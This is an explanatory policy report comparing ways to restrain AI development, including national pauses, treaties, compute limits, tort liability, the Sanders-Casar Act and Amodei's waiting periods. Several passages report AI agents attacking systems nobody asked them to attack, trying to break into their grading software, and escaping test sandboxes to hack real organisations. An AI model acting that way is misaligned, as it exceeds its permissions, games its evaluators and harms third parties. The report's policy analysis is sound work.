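# Policies for restraining AI: national pauses, international agreements, compute limits and tort liability

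## What restraint policies are and how they differ

AI restraint policies are rules that aim to slow, limit or stop the development or use of artificial intelligence, or to make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. The strictest would temporarily forbid companies in one country, or in many, to train more powerful models. Others would limit the computing power available for training. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable built so far, which come from a small number of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

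Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, divided the options into two groups. Governments can restrain development, the making of new models, through a pause led by the United States, an international treaty or restrictions on computing power ("compute"). They can also restrain deployment, the use of finished models, for example through tort law, under which a person who suffers a wrongful harm can sue for compensation. Harrison was studying whether protests had held back technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and made this division only in a footnote, to explain why the study counted any of these outcomes as restraint. It is still a useful starting point, though the line between development and deployment is blurry.

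### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it (its weights) when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model by training it on narrower material and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They then combine the model with other software, such as filters and a chat window, deploy it, and keep updating it afterwards.

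A company can deploy a model without releasing it, for example by using it for its own research before any customer sees it. When it releases the model, it can offer access through a service it controls or publish the weights for anyone to download. The company can switch off its service later, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

A model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a sense of the scale. According to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take a standard laptop 30 million years. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000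 in total. Pre-training requires chips in these numbers, and they are hard to hide, so compute policies affect this stage most.

A model's ability also depends on training done after pre-training. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models, and ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. After pre-training, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Kaplan explains that large-scale reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal after pre-training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is a tenth of the compute for the run Josh You had in mind.

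A pause usually bars developers from starting pre-training runs above a stated level, while everyone can keep using existing models. A treaty does the same in several countries at once. Compute limits restrict the supply or use of chips, and can also constrain post-training and everyday use, which need hardware too. Tort law applies after someone is hurt and forbids nothing in advance.

### Five questions

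The instruments come apart more clearly under five questions. The table answers them for the usual form of each.

| | Pause by one country | Treaty | Compute limits | Tort liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it restrain? | Training of new frontier models in that country | Training of new frontier models in all member countries | Access to chips, or the size of training runs | Conduct that wrongfully harms others |
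| Who imposes it? | One government | Several governments, by agreement | Governments that host data centres or control the supply of chips | Courts, when an injured person sues |
| Does it act before or after harm? | Before | Before | Before | After, though the prospect of paying has an effect earlier |
| How do authorities enforce it? | Inspections, orders and fines | Checks on compliance, then sanctions or other diplomatic pressure | Chip monitoring and export controls | Awards of damages |
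| What ends it? | A date, a condition or a repeal | Expiry, withdrawal or collapse after a breach | A repeal, though better methods and chips weaken it sooner | Nothing, unless legislators or judges change the law |

The most fundamental of these differences is timing. A rule that acts before harm occurs has to rely on a forecast. If officials ban training models above some level because they expect them to be too dangerous, the ban also covers models that would have been harmless. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, compares this with drug approval in the United States, where medicines are mostly safe and effective but approval costs so much that few new ones arrive. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful one expects the unregulated product to be. It looks well worth making for a technology that might kill everybody, but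 terrible for one whose worst failing is spam.

Tort law leaves developers to estimate the risks of their own models. Suppose a company sees a 1% chance that its model will cause $10 billion of damage, and expects to pay in full if it does. The expected cost is $100 million, so the company has reason to spend up to that much on removing the danger. But if the company could only ever pay $1 billion, its expected cost would fall to $10 million, and people who never agreed to the risk would bear the other $90 million. Tort law also cannot compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

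For these reasons liability alone looks like a weak restraint on the largest risks, and few of its supporters want to rely on it alone. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they say lawsuits could fill the gap until regulation arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company that has complied with every AI regulation should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

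When a restraint ends matters nearly as much as how it begins, and people who support a "pause" often disagree about how long it should last. The best-known proposal, a 2023 open letter, called for six months. Others in the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes would pause for as long as the leading country's head start lasts, until a regulator is in place, or indefinitely. Matthew Barnett, one of the participants, worried that a temporary measure might become permanent, citing the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests. Compute limits, by contrast, weaken over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less training compute. Developers can therefore do more each year with the chips they are allowed.

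### Where the categories run together

Real proposals usually combine policies from more than one column of the table. The pause discussed in the 2023 debate, for example, was also a treaty and a compute limit. Participants broadly agreed that in a successful pause, the governments that took part would ban models trained with more compute than, say, GPT-4. They would monitor high-performance chips to catch violators at home, and refuse to sell those chips to countries outside the agreement to hold them back.

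A national pause can also depend on what other countries do. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Chinese companies already build models near the frontier. If the United States stopped and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, and China would catch up in the meantime. One answer is for Congress to pass a pause that takes effect only when China adopts its own. Such a national law would in effect be an international agreement.

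Tort law can apply to development as well as deployment, although Harrison put it on the deployment side. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, examines liability for both developing and releasing a model. An incident in 2026 shows how a claim over development might arise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software that was grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but if it had been serious, the victims would have had a grievance against the developer whether or not the model ever went on sale.

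Some other cases are harder to place:

- A company's own delay, such as the six weeks by which Anthropic put off pre-training its next model according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, resembles a tiny unilateral pause, except that no law stands behind it and the company can end it at will.
- An export ban on chips is a compute limit that a country places on foreign developers while leaving its own alone.
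- Export controls can also halt deployment, as in June 2026, when the White House used them to shut down two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an episode covered by thezvi, in *AI #173*.
- A local ban on data centres is a compute limit with a large hole in it, because the developer can build somewhere else.
- A licence that a developer must obtain before release restrains deployment, yet acts before harm, so it matches none of Harrison's four examples.

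The licence is the most important of these because much of what AI companies have lately asked for resembles one. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might later coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a release or a training run. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which restricts a company's internal use of its own model rather than training as such or release.

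### Why the argument is happening now

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own, so they could teach researchers little about controlling systems that can. By September 2026 Amodei had changed course, both because of the swarm and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated this speed-up at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI doing AI research probably caused more than half of the acceleration.

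In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The letter had 1,293 signatures, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. The employees wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which explains why companies would ask for rules that bind them.

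People can support restraint on AI without supporting a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want to limit how far superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) may outstrip people. They would have developers show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman's view has changed. His book *The Coming Wave*, which Harrison disputed in 2023, held that even slowing AI down was not an available option. Suleyman,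 who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has since told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".

Opponents object for different reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that it would impose fixed costs that large firms can absorb and small firms cannot. This objection has some force, but it is weaker against rules that cover only frontier models, which small firms rarely train. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose objected on safety grounds that a pause would send the least careful researchers to work for labs in countries that had not paused. Some critics think the companies'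 proposals are far too weak. thezvi doubts that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely at all, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

On 29 September, the leading developers signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could identify no new laws or real enforcement.

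## A pause by one country

A unilateral pause is a halt that one government imposes on its own AI developers, whatever other countries do. The debate centers on the United States because the leading companies are there. Starting a pause would be fairly easy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the US government could make companies slow frontier development today "with essentially no further preparation". It is much less clear that a pause would make anyone safer, because developers abroad could carry on.

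The case for the United States pausing alone is that American companies are ahead, so they can stop for a while without anyone overtaking them. Their rivals advance partly by copying them, so the rivals will slow down too. Researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer, and the government can lift the pause before the lead is gone. If the claim about copying is wrong, the argument still works, but the pause has to be shorter. It fails if American companies have no lead, if researchers cannot use the time well, or if the government cannot lift the pause in time.

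### How long the lead would last

Suppose the strongest foreign rival, working at its usual pace, would need L months to reach the level at which American companies stopped. If it works at r times that pace during the pause, the lead lasts L/r months. A 12-month lead lasts 12 months if the rival keeps its usual pace (r = 1) and 24 months if it slows to half speed (r = 0.5). The rival might also speed up (r > 1), for example because its government sees an opportunity and spends more.

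| Months until the rival catches up | Rival speeds up by a quarter (r = 1.25) | Rival keeps its pace (r = 1) | Rival slows to half its pace (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 6 months | 4.8 | 6 | 12 |
| Lead of 12 months | 9.6 | 12 | 24 |

Few people put a number on the American lead over China, but Amodei does. He thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the account of the November essay in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", which is too vague to help much in planning a pause. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if it is measured by when Chinese companies could push the frontier forward themselves. The commentator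 Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also puts China far behind. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress, and cites AI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, as the best evidence.

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's figure most naturally means that today's Chinese models are about as good as American models were six to twelve months ago. The formula uses the time the rival will take to reach the current American level, which is the same number only if both sides move at the same speed. Six months of recent American progress might take Chinese developers twelve months if they have had no speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic, but would take them six if they have. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.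 That may be too pessimistic, but a government that meant to pause for exactly as long as its lead lasted would be relying on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of two.

80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. Stealing the best American model would let China catch up immediately for most purposes, though it might still be unable to train the next one. A pause that left security as it is would therefore protect less of a lead than the table suggests. 80,000 Hours proposes that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models, which would amount to a small pause with a clear condition for ending it.

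### Whether rivals would slow down

A company that follows has an easier job than one that leads. It can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, reuse the leader's published methods, and avoid approaches that failed. Even an announcement that something works helps a competitor decide what to try next. Supporters of a pause therefore answer the worry about China by arguing that rivals would slow down without leading American companies to imitate.

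The reply is a good one, but it applies less to the period before the rival catches up. When a pause begins, the American models are still better than the rival's, and most proposals leave them in use, so the rival can go on learning from them until it draws level. This means r probably stays close to 1 for most of that period and falls towards the end. If a rival starts 12 months behind and covers the first nine months of ground at full pace and the last three at half pace, it catches up after 15 months, only three months later than if it had never slowed.

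The slowdown is more valuable after that point, because a rival that has drawn level but cannot easily go further will take longer to build something more dangerous than anything that exists now. If copying matters as much as supporters think, a US pause would do more to delay dangerous AI worldwide than to preserve America's lead. That should appeal to people who mainly fear losing control of AI, but not to those who mainly fear Chinese superiority. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses stems from which of the two people fear more.

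Other effects would raise r. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted that governments outside a pause would use it to try to leap ahead. Belrose also expected illegal labs to appear inside the pausing country and rent hardware abroad to avoid detection. No country has paused, so neither prediction has been tested.

### What researchers could do with the time

Belrose's main objection was that a pause would damage alignment research, which it was supposed to help. The aim of this research is to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and it depends on trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting. If the law holds models at the level of GPT-4, researchers can only learn about models like GPT-4. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and mostly did theory. Belrose thought little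 of that theory turned out to be useful and some of it was misleading.

This argument was strong in 2023, when researchers could only theorise about AI models breaking into real systems. It is weaker now because they have several cases to study, so a pause would stop development at a much more informative point. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists some cases from the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, along with four other services. Claude models got from outside test environments into the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access.

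According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. thezvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

Belrose's point still limits how long a pause can be useful, because some failures presumably appear only in models more capable than today's and can't be found by studying current ones. That would be a problem for a ten-year pause, but a unilateral pause would have to end after something like six to 24 months to preserve the country's lead, and existing models could surely keep researchers busy that long. The more practical worry is that companies might not use the time for safety at all. A ban on large training runs leaves them with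 idle chips and staff, and the obvious use for both is to improve and sell the models they already have. Ending the pause when developers meet a safety standard, rather than on a fixed date they can simply wait for, would give them a reason to work on safety.

### Getting out again

A country that pauses uses up some of its lead. If it is twelve months ahead and stops for eight while its rival keeps up its usual pace, it has four months left for the next emergency. Anyone who expects the really dangerous models to arrive later therefore has reason to keep the lead until then. The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on forecasts. thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research during 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and the AI Futures Project puts it higher. If forecasts like these are right, the emergency is already close, and a country that keeps delaying a pause may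 never get to use its lead.

Belrose also warned that progress would build up behind a pause and arrive all at once when the pause ended, partly because chips would keep improving. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which gives a 16-fold gain over a ten-year pause but a gain of only about a third over one year. Companies also keep buying more chips, and this adds more to the problem than better chips do. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. If capacity kept growing at that rate through a twelve-month pause, developers would have about five times the computing power when it ended, and they could make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in several steps.

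Construction would probably slow if nobody could train larger models, so fivefold is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. A government could also raise the limit in stages, allowing somewhat larger training runs each time. Belrose doubted that real governments would be so orderly. A unilateral pause makes a gradual approach harder, because a government would be under pressure to remove the limit all at once if a foreign rival were about to catch up.

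That same pressure makes a unilateral pause less likely to be permanent. Matthew Barnett worries that a pause could become permanent, and Belrose that the machinery needed to enforce a worldwide halt could lead to permanent tyranny, but both worries make most sense when every country has paused. A country that stops alone can see what it is giving up, and its companies, generals and voters will all point it out. Still, a law can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, particularly if it doesn't specify what would end it.

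### What the delay would cost

AI does a lot of good, and a pause would postpone some of it. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". One answer is that much of the benefit does not depend on new models. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Reed argues that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, given enough data centres to run them. The column discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China stop together for a couple of years. To stop alone for two years and keep its lead, the United States would need to start twelve months ahead and have a rival that advanced at half speed.

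About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed the benefits of AI by a year, and if those benefits would have prevented every death in the world, which is an absurd assumption, then 60 million people would die whom AI would have saved. But if the pause also lowered by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive now. So for anyone who takes such a catastrophe seriously, lost benefits are a poor reason to reject a pause. The more important question is whether a pause by one country would lower the risk, and Belrose thought it would raise the risk instead.

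Calls for a pause also raise suspicions about who would gain. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and observes that a pause would be rather convenient for a company earning billions of dollars from its existing models. That is true, but it bears on the company's motives and has very little bearing on whether the option would be good to have.

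### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed American proposal for a pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would temporarily pause advanced AI, permanently ban superintelligence, and ban any system with certain warning signs. Both bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

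The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The later definition requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Dropping "match" is an improvement, since today's models already match people at many tasks. A system also counts if it has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This part of the definition remains hard to apply, because nobody can safely run a test that would settle whether a system has those capabilities.

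The warning signs matter more in practice. The Act calls them superintelligence precursor characteristics and defines them as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It gives six examples, the first of which is being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others that Reason and Roll Call mention are being able to get round restrictions and hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. The Act bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these characteristics, and it counts use solely inside the company as deployment.

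Del Schlangen points out in the Reason article that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. By the sponsors' own account, then, the Act would outlaw models that people use now. The Act's wording leaves little room to answer this serious criticism. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of a program that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model that can write code and tell a lie would seem to be banned. Pause proposals usually leave existing models alone. If the Act removes them, Reed's answer about the downsides of delay no longer works, because it relies on current frontier models to drive years of innovation.

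Belrose's objection also applies to the ban on possession. Read literally, the ban would make it illegal for a laboratory to keep a deceptive model in order to study why it deceives people. The federal department that the Act creates would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so its officials might allow such research, but the field would depend on their permission.

The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes. That threshold is a hundredth the size of the training run that Josh You thought would need 200,000 chips. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing anything to the public.

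The sponsors' summaries include no deadline for any of this and don't tie the end of the pause to the size of the American lead, so they leave out the last step of the argument for pausing alone. Suppose the government needs 18 months to set up the department and write the rules. With a twelve-month lead, the United States stays ahead only if its rivals slow to less than two-thirds of their usual pace. With a six-month lead, they would have to slow to less than a third. An administration that disliked the rules could also publish weak ones to end the pause early, and one that disliked AI could delay them to prolong it. Barnett's worry applies more to this proposal than to unilateral pauses in general.

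Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for violations, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk explains that the government would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and end its business permanently. Reason magazine notes that criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. This could cover many cases, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A company that went ahead knowing that its next model might turn out to be good at deception would risk a jury finding that reckless.

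Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, and wants a federal AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Some employees of the leading AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", in a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

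The bill was unlikely to pass in September and still is, though the November midterm elections helped it. By 80,000 Hours' count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. Trump would presumably veto the bill, since he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and hopes that some Republicans might support it. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which, according to Reason, the Act mentions once and never defines.

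### Waiting periods instead of a pause

Amodei's plan of 30 November responds to the same danger with much milder measures. Development would continue, but more slowly and under supervision. Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Outside testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if the testers found it unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with the access of an employee. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before they made their models more capable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

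The most original part is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which Amodei aptly compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers carry on with their older models in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra speed of the new one. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the company loses about nine days of progress over a 90-day wait. If it would double the speed of research, the company loses 90 days. The rule therefore slows progress more as AI contributes more to its own development, which is not true of a flat ban on large training runs.

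The two proposals also differ in where they put the burden of proof. The Act stops all development above the line until the government has written rules that allow it, while Amodei's plan lets development go ahead unless an assessment, a test or an official stops it. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on the quality of the assessments, and thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that companies such as xAI and Meta could not game if they chose to. thezvi also reports that the companies that have promised evaluators the same access as employees are not fully providing it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Casar responded to the plan by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts. That is a little unfair, since Amodei's post asks for a law, but Casar's real complaint is that slowing down will not be enough.

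Others think the plan gives the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture predates this plan. In August, he called an earlier proposal for testing models before release "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He said models would wait in line for tests and "China's gonna win if we do this". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

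In September, Sacks added that Amodei and Sam Altman should slow down if their unreleased models are frightening enough to justify it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post addressed to the two men, whose companies he considers a duopoly at the frontier. He argues that they need no permission, antitrust exemption or approval process to slow down, and that their exposure to lawsuits already gives them a commercial reason to be careful.

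Sacks's two positions are difficult to hold together. If American companies slow down by choice, China gains as much ground as it would if a law had forced them to. Someone who tells the companies to go ahead and slow down cannot think that the lost ground is decisive. The remaining objection is to regulators and to rules that established companies help to write, which is a reasonable worry. But voluntary restraint has an obvious weakness, which also follows from applying the formula for national leads to companies. Amodei estimates that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone therefore has a lead, L, of perhaps two or three months, and its domestic rivals have no reason to slow down.

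### The companies' own delays

Two companies have paused or delayed training anyway. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It says it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on future ones, except for safety research.

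These are tiny tests of a national pause, but they are the only ones available. They suggest that a developer can stop a frontier programme and, in OpenAI's case, restart it within a fortnight. They also suggest that competitors do not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

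Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled its effect, and their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of the delay itself. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic has delayed only one training run. Its researchers can keep working with the models they have, and Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. They go six weeks without the additional help that the next model would have provided. If that help would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets them back two and a half days. The delay doesn't slow the other companies, and one of them might be the first to reach dangerous capabilities in any case.

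A law that stopped every American developer would not leak in this way to domestic competitors, so a six-week national pause should gain a good deal more than two or three days. It would still leak through continued research on smaller models and through developers abroad. The first leak depends on how strictly the government writes the rule, and closing the second would require the cooperation of other countries.

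## A pause agreed between countries

A multilateral pause is a halt that two or more countries adopt by agreement, each on condition that the others comply. It would fix the biggest weakness of a national pause, because foreign developers would stop too and nobody would have to guess how long a lead would last. But each government would have to verify that the others had stopped. How hard this is depends partly on technology and partly on how much the governments want to stop.

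### Two ways to see the race

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and holding back. The table ranks the four outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first. The left half shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would most like to race while the other holds back. The right half shows an assurance game, in which each would most like both to hold back.

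| | Prisoner's dilemma: B holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: B races | Assurance game: B holds back | Assurance game: B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing, whether or not state B races. A's payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own. An agreement works only if it makes racing worse for each state than holding back, which requires catching and punishing states that cheat.

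In the assurance game, A wants to hold back as long as B does, and races only because it fears that B will. An agreement mainly has to make each state confident that the other will hold back. If the payoff numbers showed how much each state valued the outcomes, and not just how it ranked them, each should hold back whenever it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same.

A government that sees AI chiefly as a source of wealth and military power is in the prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it, is in the assurance game, because winning the race could mean causing the disaster. Suppose winning alone is worth W to a state, a catastrophe would be a loss of C, and racing brings a probability c of catastrophe. Roughly, the state is in the prisoner's dilemma only if (1 − c)W is greater than cC, since otherwise racing against a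 rival that has stopped isn't worthwhile. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state should stop when its rival has stopped and it puts the danger above 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood this would agree to stop. That seems right for leaders who accept the figure, but plenty don't. A race can also start if just one state has prisoner's dilemma incentives, meaning it prefers to race whatever the other does. A state that would prefer mutual restraint will still race if it expects the other to.

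President Trump's public remarks mostly suggest that the United States has the preferences of a country in a prisoner's dilemma. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's preferences are harder to read. Xi has called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but this is weak evidence that China would keep to a mutual halt, because a country that is behind gains from a halt whether or not it fears AI.

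Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but a product of choices, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is right in that governments' rankings of the outcomes depend on what their leaders believe, and a bad enough accident could change those beliefs in a week. Until their beliefs change, a government that ranks the outcomes as in the left half of the table still has a reason to race, even when told it has a choice.

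### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains G if it secretly trains a forbidden model and gets away with it, but suffers a penalty S if the other parties catch it. If they catch it with probability d, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)G and its expected loss is dS. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off on average when dS is greater than (1 − d)G. The penalty must exceed a quarter of the gain if the chance of detection is 80%, the whole gain if it is 50%, and four times the gain if it is 20%.

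A state that finished a superintelligence before anyone noticed might be impossible to punish, so d has to mean the chance that others find the project before it succeeds. Slow projects are therefore much easier to deter than quick ones. Inspectors who have a 40% chance of finding a secret project in any one year have a 78% chance of finding it within three years. This is a good reason to keep unmonitored groups of chips small, since a secret project with few chips takes longer to finish.

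The penalty is the weaker half of the formula because no court can fine the United States or China. The other side can cut off trade or resume the race, but resuming the race is a much weaker threat against a state that has cheated its way to a long lead. G also varies between states. A state that truly fears superintelligence has little to gain from building one secretly and would hardly need monitoring. But other governments can't see what it truly fears, so negotiators have to assume that every state is tempted to cheat.

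### What the draft treaties contain

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published it in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* goes through its fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to other countries, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

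The core of the draft is a set of compute thresholds.

| Training run | What the draft imposes |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance with code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use of listed techniques only |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | A ban |
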